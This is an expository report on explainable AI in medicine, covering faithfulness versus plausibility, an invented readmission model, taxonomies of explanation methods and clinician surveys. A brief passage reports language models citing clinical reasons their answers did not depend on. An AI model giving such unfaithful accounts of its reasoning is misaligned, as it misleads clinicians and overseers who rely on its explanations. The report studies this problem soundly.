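# Classifying AI explanations and refining them with expert feedback

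## What it means to explain an AI system's output

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods for telling people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system behaves in general. An explanation is information given to a person, such as a list of the details that raised a patient's risk score, a coloured overlay (a heatmap) marking the parts of an X-ray that most affected the output, or a few sentences of text. Many of the hardest cases are in medicine, because a doctor has to decide whether to act on the output and a patient bears the consequences.

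### Why the reasons are hard to read

A trained model is a mathematical function that takes input features, such as a patient's age or a region of an image, and returns an output, such as a probability or a diagnosis. Developers choose the function's general form. A training procedure then adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs for past cases come close to the known answers. The parameters can come to reflect any pattern in those cases that helps match the answers, including patterns that nobody anticipated or would have approved.

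A person can understand a model with few parameters by reading them. Logistic regression puts one weight on each feature, so a doctor can see how age affects the score by looking at its weight. Neural networks pass the input through many layers of arithmetic, and reading the numbers no longer helps much. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 6,963,081 parameters on chest X-rays. They described the available methods for finding which features drove its predictions, including heatmaps, as inexact. Language models are far bigger. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in March 2025 that a model's strategies are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes, and that its developers don't understand how models do most of the things they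 do. Developers can print out every number in a model, but they can't learn how it does these things just by reading them.

An explanation of an AI system's output is supposed to give the user grounds for following or ignoring it. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) gives the example of a refused loan, where the applicant should be able to recognise unfair treatment if the decision was based on skin colour or a proxy for it. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (2023) says explanations are valuable when a pathologist disagrees with the system and somebody has to decide which to trust. The same article warns that an explanation produced by a separate procedure after training is a simplified approximation of the model. Such an explanation can reinforce the user's confirmation bias, and a dishonest developer can use it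 to attribute a decision to an acceptable but irrelevant feature.

People wanted computers to explain their output long before neural networks became dominant. MYCIN was an early expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists, and it identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) recount in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* that such programs drew logical inferences over human-readable symbols, so they could print a trace of their steps, which became the basis for explanation. Speith dates the beginnings of explainable AI to the 1980s, when expert systems were at their height. But these systems coped badly with the uncertainty of real cases, and MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Statistical learning handled uncertainty better but was harder to interpret.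 Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, revived interest in explanation so quickly that Speith knew of six papers from 2021 alone that proposed classifications of explanation methods.

### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

The field has grown this quickly without first agreeing on its terms. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of software that analyses microscope images of tissue, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) complain that authors use three central words inconsistently, and propose a definition for each.

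On this account, interpretability is a property of the model itself: a pathologist can follow how input becomes output without any added explanation. One example is a logistic regression that predicts tumour grade from the size of cell nuclei, the number of dividing cells and the density of glands. Explainability concerns something supplied with the output, such as a heatmap, and whether it is good evidence about that output. Transparency concerns whether the developer has published the architecture, the make-up of the training data and the known failures. A system can have one of these properties without another. For example, a vendor can supply a heatmap for every slide while withholding everything about the training data, and a model with billions of parameters remains unreadable even if a laboratory publishes every weight.

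Many good papers ignore these distinctions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an influential paper on language-processing systems, uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably and says so in a footnote. "Transparency" is used even less consistently. Innani and colleagues use it to mean documentation, some of the classifications that Speith reviewed apply "transparent" to models simple enough to read, and Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the words that others use for the accuracy of an explanation. A hospital that asks for a "transparent" system could receive any of these. It therefore helps to find out what each paper is evaluating before comparing their claims.

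### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility matters most for the rest of this report. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in medicine depends on how well it agrees with what a domain expert believes. A developer can easily make explanations plausible without making them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which one component produces the output and a second learns to write explanations from examples that people wrote. The explanations resemble human reasons because the second component was trained to imitate them, but nothing in the system's design makes them describe how the first component computed the output.

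Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested for this gap in medical question answering. They gave six language models 150 questions from a US medical licensing benchmark and asked for each answer and the clinical concepts behind it. Then they deleted the cited concepts from the question, one at a time, and asked again. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that the likely finding was a low level of parathyroid hormone, and its cited reasons included the malformed features and the mother's substance use. A paediatrician might well mention both, but deleting either one did not change the answer, while deleting the heart defect did. Across all models and questions, only 23.3 percent of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

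That figure probably overstates the problem. If several signs point to the same diagnosis, a model can use all of them and still give the same answer when one is removed. A test that only counts changed answers will miss a concept that makes an answer more or less likely without changing it. Most of the six models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Still, a fluent list of sound clinical reasons is poor evidence that the answer depended on them.

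Images give a cleaner case. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took trained image classifiers and replaced their learned weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever the network had learned. The heatmaps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, did not change. They still traced the outline of the object, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model at all. A heatmap that survives the destruction of the network cannot be describing what the network learned, however sensible it looks. (Two other methods in the same experiments, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, did respond to the change.)

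Conversely, an explanation can be faithful even though no expert would accept it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods tested produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the model exactly, since it was part of the model, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous.

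The project's neural networks ranked patients by risk more accurately than logistic regression did. On one dataset they scored 0.86 against 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team still chose logistic regression. They reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too, which they could have repaired, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also have received aggressive treatment, and a network may have learned from this that pregnancy lowers risk. The implausible explanation was useful because it exposed a fault that a more agreeable one would have hidden.

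People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether it seems reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Comparing a heatmap with an expert's drawing does not establish faithfulness either. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes this point for brain tumours, where a heatmap can cover the lesion closely while the classifier also uses evidence from elsewhere in the scan. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, mostly by changing the input or the model and observing the effects. These tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

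An explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful to the model. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so perfect faithfulness is impossible for a complicated model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for asking how faithful a method is on a given task or kind of input. The answers vary. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), an audit of medical heatmaps, found that every vision-language model it tested failed at least one of three checks, while classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three.

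### Causal validity and causability

Related ideas go by other names in pathology. Innani and colleagues, for example, call an explanation causally valid if the feature it highlights influences the model's prediction. If a heatmap highlights cribriform glands, a sieve-like growth pattern associated with high-grade prostate cancer, but masking the glands does not change the prediction, the explanation fails this test even if a pathologist finds it convincing. Causal validity covers much of faithfulness but not all of it, because an explanation can name one feature that influences the prediction and omit two others. It also concerns only the model, so the asthma rule would pass even though asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia.

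Their other term, causability, comes from Holzinger and colleagues, who modelled it on "usability". It is the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a particular setting. Holzinger and colleagues treat causability as a property of a person and explainability as a property of a system. Innani and colleagues instead treat causability as a property of the explanation, as judged by an expert, and would measure it largely by whether pathologists agree with what the explanation highlights. This brings it close to plausibility, though an expert can agree with an explanation without learning anything about causes from it. An explanation that correctly shows that a model relies on slide edges or tissue folds has causal validity but no causability. Innani and colleagues hold that clinical trust needs both.

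### A model small enough to check

With a real network nobody knows the right explanation in advance, which makes it hard to see where a method goes wrong. An invented model avoids the difficulty. Suppose a hospital estimates the risk, in percentage points, that a patient will have to return after discharge:

Risk = 10 + 20A + 10B + 6C + 12AB

A is 1 if the patient had an earlier admission and 0 if not. B is 1 if the patient has poor kidney function. C is 1 if staff took the patient's X-ray with a portable scanner. The last term adds 12 points only when A and B are both 1. That leaves eight possible kinds of patient:

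| Earlier admission (A) | Poor kidney function (B) | Portable scanner (C) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 52 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 58 |

This form is realistic. Caruana and colleagues used the same kinds of terms, for single features and for pairs of features, to model hospital readmission within 30 days using data on hundreds of thousands of patients.

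C is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it. The type of scanner doesn't cause readmission, but staff use the portable one for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so those patients were already very ill. Zech and colleagues raised the possibility that a network could similarly learn to give portable X-rays a higher probability of pneumonia, though they did not show that theirs did. They found that a network could distinguish portable images taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and that pneumonia was more common in the ward images (41.1 percent against 32.8). A model that relies on such a feature can predict well for years and then fail when a hospital changes how it uses its scanners.

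Take the patient with all three features, whose score is 58. A note that puts the score down to the earlier admission and the kidneys would satisfy most clinicians, and it leaves out 6 points that came from the scanner. An attribution, which is an explanation that gives each feature a share of the credit for an output, would have to list the scanner to be faithful, and a clinician would want to strike it out. The clinician is right about the medicine. But striking the scanner from the note changes only the note, and the next patient with the same three features will score 58 as well. (How to divide the 12 points that A and B earn together is a separate problem, and different methods divide them differently.)

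A team first classifies the available methods, chooses one that suits the person and the question, computes the explanation and tests it against the model. The team collects corrections from experts only after this test, because experts who correct an unfaithful explanation may be correcting something the model never did. The team then revises the explanation or the model, and finally tests whether users make better decisions.

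## How explanation methods are classified

Reviewers disagree about how to classify the many methods for explaining AI models, but most start with the same few distinctions. Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that classify explanation methods and found only three distinctions common to the group: whether the explanation is part of the model, whether the method needs access to the model's internals, and how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.

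### Stage, applicability and scope

Stage is the point at which the explanation arises. An intrinsic explanation is part of the model's own computation, as with the invented readmission formula, where a doctor can directly read the 20 points for an earlier admission. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training. Speith calls the intrinsic kind "ante-hoc" and warns that whether people can read such a model depends on its size. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the features. People can follow five questions, but a tree with five thousand is unreadable and may need a post hoc method as well.

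In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) also recognise blended models, which join a readable part to a neural network, and self-explaining models, which output an explanation along with their answer.

Applicability describes how much access to the model a method needs. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. For example, anyone who could submit patient data to the readmission model and read the scores could fill in its eight-row table without seeing the formula. A model-specific method uses the model's internals, such as a network's weights or its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a value in the network changes. A hospital that buys a closed product from a vendor can use only model-agnostic methods. Sokol and Flach, whose scheme Speith reviewed, add a middle category for methods that work on one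 family of models, such as those built from decision trees.

Scope is the range of cases that an explanation covers. A local explanation covers one output, and a global one covers the model's behaviour over many cases. Sokol and Flach add an intermediate scope, the cohort, which is a group of cases. In the readmission model, poor kidney function adds 10 points for patients with no earlier admission and 22 for patients who have had one. A cohort explanation would show this difference. A single average would be wrong for both groups, and an explanation for one patient would not reveal that the groups differ.

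Reviewers draw these lines in different places. Innani and colleagues include a regional or slide level in their diagram of the axes, but in their text they count a whole slide as local. They also call an explanation that covers a cohort global, whereas Sokol and Flach would place it one level lower.

Stage, applicability and scope are not quite independent, though Innani and colleagues describe them that way. Schwalbe and Finzel count every intrinsic explanation as model-specific because it belongs to one particular model, while Speith applies the distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic only to post hoc methods. On either view, no method is both intrinsic and model-agnostic. The axes are also of limited use for distinguishing pathology methods, since most are post hoc, model-specific and local, as Innani and colleagues note.

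### Format, mechanism and audience

Other properties appear in only some schemes. One is output format, which is whether a person receives the explanation as numbers, rules, text, an image or a mixture. It depends little on the method. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, point out that a developer can present the results of SHAP, a popular method for dividing an output among the features, as a bar chart, a table or a verbal summary.

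A method's mechanism is how it gets its information. Some methods perturb the input, which means they change it and record how the output changes. Others use the model's structure, such as its gradients. A few combine the results of several explanation methods, or alter the model's architecture to make it easier to explain. Methods with the same mechanism can produce different kinds of explanation. For example, perturbation can produce a ranking of features or a surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates the complicated one.

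Dhar and colleagues name four audiences for explanations: developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients. Audience describes how a method is used more than the method itself, and one person can belong to several groups. Dhar and colleagues therefore offer their pairings of methods with audiences only as starting points.

In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) classify explanations by the part of a project they cover: the data, the analysis set-up, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality, or the channel that carries explanations to users. They criticize most earlier surveys for concentrating on the output. The readmission model example supports their view, because a simple tabulation of the records could have shown that the portable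 scanner was linked with sicker patients before anyone trained a model.

### Speith's four kinds of taxonomy

An author has to decide which of these properties comes first. Speith found four approaches to this in the eleven papers and suggested a readership for each.

A functioning-based taxonomy sorts explanation methods by how they work. Samek and Müller, for example, distinguish methods that perturb inputs, methods that exploit a model's structure, and methods that combine other explanations. Speith recommends this approach to people who want to invent new methods, since it lets them see which principles others have already tried.

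A result-based taxonomy sorts methods by what they produce: feature importance, surrogate models or examples. Speith cites a taxonomy by McDermid and colleagues that mostly follows this approach. Sorting by result suits people choosing a method for an application, who usually know what kind of explanation their users need. Many people can quickly understand an example or a list of important features, but Speith thinks a surrogate model is more useful to someone with a solid background in machine learning. Sorting only by mechanism or only by result leaves out information the other would capture, so Speith concludes that an adequate classification needs both.

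Five of the eleven papers take the conceptual approach, which classifies each method along several separate dimensions, usually stage, applicability and scope. Speith recommends it for an overview of the field and for work across disciplines, because an author can add whatever dimension a project requires. The drawback is that an author can add so many dimensions that the reader no longer gets an overview, as with the more than 30 that Sokol and Flach list.

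The other four papers mix the approaches. They divide methods by stage and applicability, and then into four groups: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith considers these papers best for newcomers because they cover so many methods, but later advises caution with mixed taxonomies. This advice is awkward because newcomers are least likely to notice the taxonomies' flaws. For example, "simplification" means building a surrogate, but a newcomer could easily think it means simplifying the original model.

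Speith's pairings are sensible suggestions about who would find each arrangement convenient. Speith argued for them without testing them on readers, and did not claim to have reviewed the literature systematically.

### Where corrections fit

Schwalbe and Finzel searched much more widely, reviewing over 70 surveys and discussing more than 50 of them individually. They merged the terms into one taxonomy that follows the steps of building an explanation system. A developer starts with the problem, including the task and how readable the model is, then specifies the explainer's inputs, outputs, interactivity and any mathematical constraints. The metrics come last, and Schwalbe and Finzel sort them by whether a measurement needs no people, people doing a simplified task, or people doing the real task.

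Interactivity matters most for expert feedback, because stage, applicability and scope describe only the information that a person receives. Schwalbe and Finzel distinguish between inspecting an explanation and correcting it. Users inspect an explanation by exploring its parts or comparing it with alternatives, and correct it by sending a judgement back, for example by relabelling a case, changing the weight of a feature or adding a constraint to a generated explanation. In this taxonomy, a clinician who removes the scanner from a list of reasons is correcting the explanation.

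A developer can add correction to different kinds of model. Schwalbe and Finzel list four correcting systems, two of which use post hoc explanations and two of which use readable models.

The category is still too broad. Schwalbe and Finzel write that feedback lets the user adapt the explainer "and thus the explanandum", meaning the thing being explained, usually the model. But adapting the explainer does not always change the model. Striking the scanner from the note, for example, left the readmission model as it was. Elsewhere they define correctability more strictly, as the ability to adapt the system itself so that it decides correctly, either by relabelling data or by constraining how the model learns. A program that only edits notes would not meet that definition. A classification should therefore record whether a feedback system changes the explanation or the model.

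### Schemes from 2025 and 2026

The pathology review by Innani and colleagues, from August 2026, combines three axes with five families of method. The families are backpropagation (working backwards through a network from its output, using gradients), perturbation, features, concepts and examples. This is a mixed scheme in Speith's sense. Backpropagation and perturbation are mechanisms, while features, concepts and examples are kinds of result, so one method can fit two families. SHAP and LIME both perturb the input and report how much each feature mattered, but Innani and colleagues put SHAP under features and LIME under perturbation.

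Attention is also awkward to classify. Some networks compute attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes to the answer, and a developer can display those weights as a heatmap. The weights are intrinsic explanations because the network uses them in its computation. Innani and colleagues nonetheless group attention with the backpropagation methods, which are mostly post hoc, and say they do so for convenience.

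In August 2025, Dhar and colleagues published a scheme organised around who needs an explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. Their main addition to the usual axes is a split between behavioural methods, which relate inputs to outputs, and mechanistic methods, which try to identify the internal parts that carry out a computation. Different research communities developed the two kinds and still work mostly separately. Dhar and colleagues remark that people often call behavioural methods "post-hoc", but mechanistic methods are usually post hoc too, because researchers apply them to networks that have finished training.

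The split also does not depend on whether a method needs access to a model's internals. Probing, which tests what information a network's internal values contain, counts as behavioural in this scheme even though it needs those values. Schwalbe and Finzel treat interactivity as a property in its own right, while Dhar and colleagues list it as one of four delivery formats. Their interactive format consists of tools for trying out changes and moving between layers of detail, which covers inspection but has no obvious place for a doctor's correction.

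*GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations; Zhong, October 2026) classifies the steps of a procedure instead of the whole method. Each step has one of five roles: interpreting the data, reading a mechanism inside the model, recording the model's outputs, carrying out an additional post hoc analysis, or selecting and presenting findings to a recipient. A record lists every claim with its source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it relies on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations. The selecting step may not introduce new claims. If a necessary source is missing, the record must mark the gap.

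This exposes differences that a reader could not see in the finished explanation. A clinician would read the same rule, such as "earlier admission and poor kidneys mean high risk", whether the model uses it to make predictions or it comes from a surrogate fitted to imitate a neural network. The record would also help with the flattering note about the readmission model. If the team's analysis had attributed 6 points to the scanner, the record would include that finding, and anyone could see that the team left it out when choosing what to show.

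### Six methods on the same axes

The table below places six common methods on the axes described so far. SHAP divides an output among the features. LIME fits a simple surrogate to the model's behaviour near one case. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap from a network's gradients. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, such as necrosis (dead tissue), and then computes its answer from them. A counterfactual is a version of a case changed so that the model would give a different output.

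| Method | Stage | Applicability | Scope | Mechanism | Result | Usual format | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Post hoc | Agnostic; some versions specific | Local; global if combined over many cases | Perturbation | Feature importance | Numbers or chart | Developers, validators |
| LIME | Post hoc | Agnostic | Local | Perturbation | Surrogate, read as feature importance | Numbers or marked image | Developers, validators |
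| Grad-CAM | Post hoc | Specific | Local | Model structure | Feature importance | Heatmap | Developers, validators, operators |
| Concept bottleneck model | Intrinsic | Specific | Local; global if the final step is readable | Architecture | Concepts | Named concepts with scores | Validators, operators |
| Small decision tree | Intrinsic | Specific | Local and global | None: the model is the explanation | Rules | Diagram or text | All four groups |
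| Counterfactual | Post hoc | Usually agnostic | Local | Search over changed inputs | Altered example | Text | Operators, validators, subjects |

The audiences for the post hoc methods follow Dhar and colleagues, who focus on such methods, so the audiences for the tree and the concept bottleneck model are inferred from who could read them. The table has no column for interactivity because it depends on the software a developer builds around a method.

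Several cells need two values, and a newer variant of a method can belong in a different cell. Zhong describes CBM-zero, which takes an ordinary trained network and constructs a map from its internal values to concepts. Building the map is a post hoc analysis, but the way the converted model gets from concepts to answers is an intrinsic explanation of that converted model. Counterfactual methods vary too. Another method that Zhong discusses is model-specific because it searches the internal structure of a random forest (a collection of decision trees).

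### Overlapping categories and conflicting labels

LIME is the hardest method to place in a mixed taxonomy. It builds a simpler model, ranks the features, can present the ranking as a marked image and explains one case at a time, so it belongs to all four bottom-level groups. Diagrams that set those groups side by side suggest that a method belongs to only one. Two of the four papers with mixed taxonomies also leave visual and local explanations out of the model-specific branch, although Grad-CAM is visual, local and model-specific.

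Authors also classify the same method differently. In the papers that Speith compared, LIME is variously described as a surrogate model, an explanation by simplification or a measure of feature importance. This disagreement is partly a matter of wording, since "surrogate" and "simplification" name the same category. Other disagreements, such as the one over counterfactuals, are harder to attribute to wording. Belle and Papantonis list counterfactuals as local explanations in their overview, but describe them in their section on simplification. McDermid and colleagues call them example-based. Speith would put them under feature relevance, because they identify the input values that would have to change.

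DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both measure how much each feature mattered, but researchers classify them in conflicting ways. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller instead say that DeepLIFT exploits the model's structure and Integrated Gradients perturbs the input. Both descriptions of Integrated Gradients have some basis, because the method measures gradients at a series of altered inputs between a reference input and the real one. A scheme that allows only one mechanism per method therefore describes Integrated Gradients incompletely.

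### What a classification cannot say about quality

Classifying an explanation method correctly may not show whether its explanations are accurate. Schwalbe and Finzel classify both Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM as post hoc, model-specific, local methods that show feature importance as an image. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the networks' weights, Grad-CAM's explanations changed but Guided Backpropagation's did not. A hospital could not have learned of this difference from any axis in the table above.

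Speith saw this gap and suggested adding fidelity, another word for faithfulness, as a dimension. Speith attributes the problem mostly to model-agnostic methods, because they ignore the model's internals. But Guided Backpropagation uses the internals and still failed, which is a reason not to rely on that rule. A fixed fidelity grade would also be hard to assign, because a method might deserve a high grade on one kind of scan but not on another.

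Intrinsic methods have a better claim to faithfulness. Schwalbe and Finzel reason that if a readable model serves as its own explanation, its fidelity is naturally 100 percent. That is true of a small decision tree, but its rules can still be medically unsound, as the rule about asthma and pneumonia showed. Innani and colleagues warn of a subtler risk with concept bottleneck models, where what a model has learned to call "stroma", the supporting tissue around a tumour, can drift away from the clinical definition. A pathologist reading the name may then misunderstand what the model is using, even though the model does use the concept it names.

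The label "self-explaining" is even riskier, because it means only that a system supplies an explanation with its answer. Schwalbe and Finzel apply it to a system in which one network classifies an image and a second, trained alongside it, writes a justification. This is close to the design Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

Usefulness is also missing. Suppose the hospital telephones every patient who scores above 40. A counterfactual for the patient who scored 58 could be that the score would have been 26 without the earlier admission. This is accurate, but nobody can act on it because the admission has already happened. Zhong makes the general point that changing an input may change a prediction even when nobody could make that change in the world.

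### Whether later schemes met Speith's complaint

Speith proposed three remedies for the confusion. The first was a combined taxonomy that keeps the conceptual dimensions, adds mechanism, result and output format, and allows a method to have several values on the same dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a measure of feature importance. The second was a searchable database of classified methods. The third was a decision tree that uses a series of questions to lead users to a suitable method. The first question might be whether the system already exists, and different fields could have separate trees.

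Schwalbe and Finzel come closest to the combined taxonomy, although they were not responding to Speith, since the first version of their paper appeared a year before Speith's. They cover most of the same dimensions, add interactivity and metrics, and classify more than 50 methods in one printed table. The table is a useful start on a database, but readers cannot search or extend it in the way Speith had in mind.

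The recent schemes give more help to people choosing a method. Innani and colleagues recommend methods for each of five clinical questions, such as where the model focused or what would change its prediction. Dhar and colleagues guide the designer through choosing the audience, then the content, then the delivery. Both schemes serve much of the purpose of Speith's decision tree. Dhar and colleagues demonstrate their process on an imagined hospital, which shows how it works but not whether it leads to better choices.

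Papers still classify explanation methods inconsistently. Schwalbe and Finzel put SHAP and LIME in the same row of their table, while Innani and colleagues put them in different families. Dhar and colleagues call SHAP a global method in their text and a local surrogate in a table caption, then choose it to explain a single patient's risk. Each placement is defensible for some use of SHAP, but a newcomer comparing the three papers would be confused, as Speith worried in 2022.

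Zhong proposes keeping the familiar labels and writing down the steps behind them. This works well for hybrid methods, such as a counterfactual search that uses SHAP to decide which features to change first. Recording the steps takes much more work than assigning a label, and Zhong states that fitting a method into the framework does not establish that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them. The comparison with earlier taxonomies rests on three methods that Zhong selected and coded alone, and no one has yet measured whether a second person would produce the same record.

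## Deciding who needs an explanation, and of what

A team can't choose an explanation method until it knows who will read the explanation and what that person has to decide. The hospital with the readmission model has several kinds of reader, and an explanation that helps one of them can be useless to another.

### Audiences and their questions

Dhar and colleagues separate their four audiences by what people know and want, because people with different job titles often have the same goal. Developers usually know a lot about computing and little about medicine, and want to find and fix faults. Doctors and other operators usually know a lot about medicine and little about computing, and want help with a decision. Validators, such as auditors and compliance officers, know something about both fields and check that a system is fair, robust and lawful. Patients may know little about either field,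 and want to understand or contest a decision that affects them.

A developer of the readmission model would ask what patterns it has learned and which of them look like mistakes. An auditor would ask whether the hospital can safely use the model on all its patients. The doctor discharging the patient who scored 58 would ask how the model produced that score and whether it left anything out. The patient would ask why the hospital did or didn't offer help after discharge.

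Other lists are longer. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) collects the audiences named in earlier papers and gives owners (managers and executives) and regulators a class each. Regulators ask much the same questions as auditors, so they fit fairly well with validators. Owners are harder to place in the scheme of four, because a manager deciding whether to buy a system mostly needs evidence that it works, and an explanation of its output does not supply that.

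### Why auditors need the whole model and doctors need one patient

Dhar and colleagues match global explanations to developers and validators, and local ones to operators and subjects. The readmission model shows why. The hospital calls every patient who scores above 40, and all of them have both an earlier admission and poor kidney function. If the display showed only the two largest contributions, an auditor could read the explanation for every patient the hospital calls and never see the scanner mentioned.

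A global explanation would list the 6 points added for the portable scanner, and the auditor could then work out their effect. At a threshold of 40 they don't change who gets a call, because the nearest possible scores are 36 and 52. But if the hospital found money for more calls and lowered the threshold to 35, patients with an earlier admission and healthy kidneys would get a call only if staff had used the scanner, which raises their score from 30 to 36. The auditor needs to know this before anyone changes the threshold, and no single patient's explanation contains it.

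The doctor is assessing one patient and may have only a few minutes. An average effect is little help, because the points for poor kidney function vary from patient to patient. The doctor needs a list of what this patient's score already counts, so that they can consider anything it leaves out, such as the fact that the patient lives alone. A doctor who doesn't know that the score includes kidney function may count it twice.

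In practice, the scope of an explanation depends more on the decision at hand than on the reader's profession. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes a 2019 study by Cai and colleagues, who interviewed pathologists about an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know how conservative or liberal its decisions were and what kind of data its developers had trained it on. These are global questions, and pathologists have good reason to ask them before they start using a tool, when they are in effect acting as validators. Auditors need local explanations when they investigate a particular patient's case.

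### Whether clinicians say they want explanations

Most clinicians say AI should explain its output, but this does not show that they can use an explanation to catch an error. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88 percent agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. When the physicians were shown false diagnoses, half trusted them, across all the explanation methods tested.

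*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 30-question survey of 26 radiologists and 20 trainees from hospitals in one metropolitan area. Of the 46 respondents, 42 called explainability necessary for trusting a model. Yet most also said that a model that explained nothing could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. Respondents ranked performance as the most important factor in judging a model's output, followed by the model's confidence and then the quality of its explanations.

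These answers are hard to reconcile, and Ketabi and colleagues call the second one unexpected. Perhaps radiologists will use tools they don't fully trust, as people do with much software. Or perhaps the ranking is the better guide, because respondents could agree that explainability is necessary without weighing it against anything else, while ranking made them choose. Ketabi and colleagues acknowledge that they asked too few questions about trust to tell which explanation is right. About half the respondents also had no significant experience with machine learning, so many of them were describing tools they had not yet used.

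In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Their participants also ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trusting a system, though they consistently asked for explanations.

*Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026) used a less direct method and got nearly the opposite result. 275 Spanish healthcare professionals rated 16 invented scenarios in which the AI system's accuracy, explainability and other properties varied. Explainability affected trust about as much as agreement within the clinical team did (0.63 and 0.64), and far more than stated accuracy did (0.10). The size of these effects depends on how widely the scenarios varied each property, so the ratio could differ in another study. Clinicians say they put validation first,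 but if this result holds up, an explanation may, worryingly, raise their trust more than evidence of accuracy does, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

### What clinicians want an explanation to contain

In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 70 percent of trainee radiologists and 86 percent of senior radiologists wanted to see that a model relied on relevant features of the image, and nearly as many chose heatmaps. Counterfactuals were the least popular choice, at 33 percent. Eighty-six percent of senior radiologists wanted explanations that used standardised scoring systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for reporting mammograms, but no trainee did. The senior group had only about 14 people, but a gap this large suggests that a team should not consult only junior staff.

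*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the readmission model. The study concerned warnings that a ward patient may die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems each saw five synthetic high-risk patients, with an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule for each patient, in random order. After each explanation, they rated from −2 to +2 whether it had increased their trust in the prediction. Attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Participants also rated attributions highest for helping them understand the model.

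The differences were small, and the gap in trust was no longer statistically significant when participants rated each type in general at the end. Brown and colleagues also measured self-reported understanding but did not test whether participants could predict what the model would do. Preferences about length were much clearer, with 30 of the 39 participants wanting only the few most important features instead of the full list. Eighteen wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

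A short list of features suits a busy ward, but it could leave out the scanner, because a spurious feature can matter without being one of the largest contributors. A hospital that gives its clinicians short lists therefore needs someone else to read the full list.

An explanation's wording matters as well as its length. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians received advice about ordering blood products before surgery. They accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or the result plus a SHAP display. This suggests that raw attribution scores are a poor format for clinicians, although acceptance is an ambiguous goal because people can also accept bad advice.

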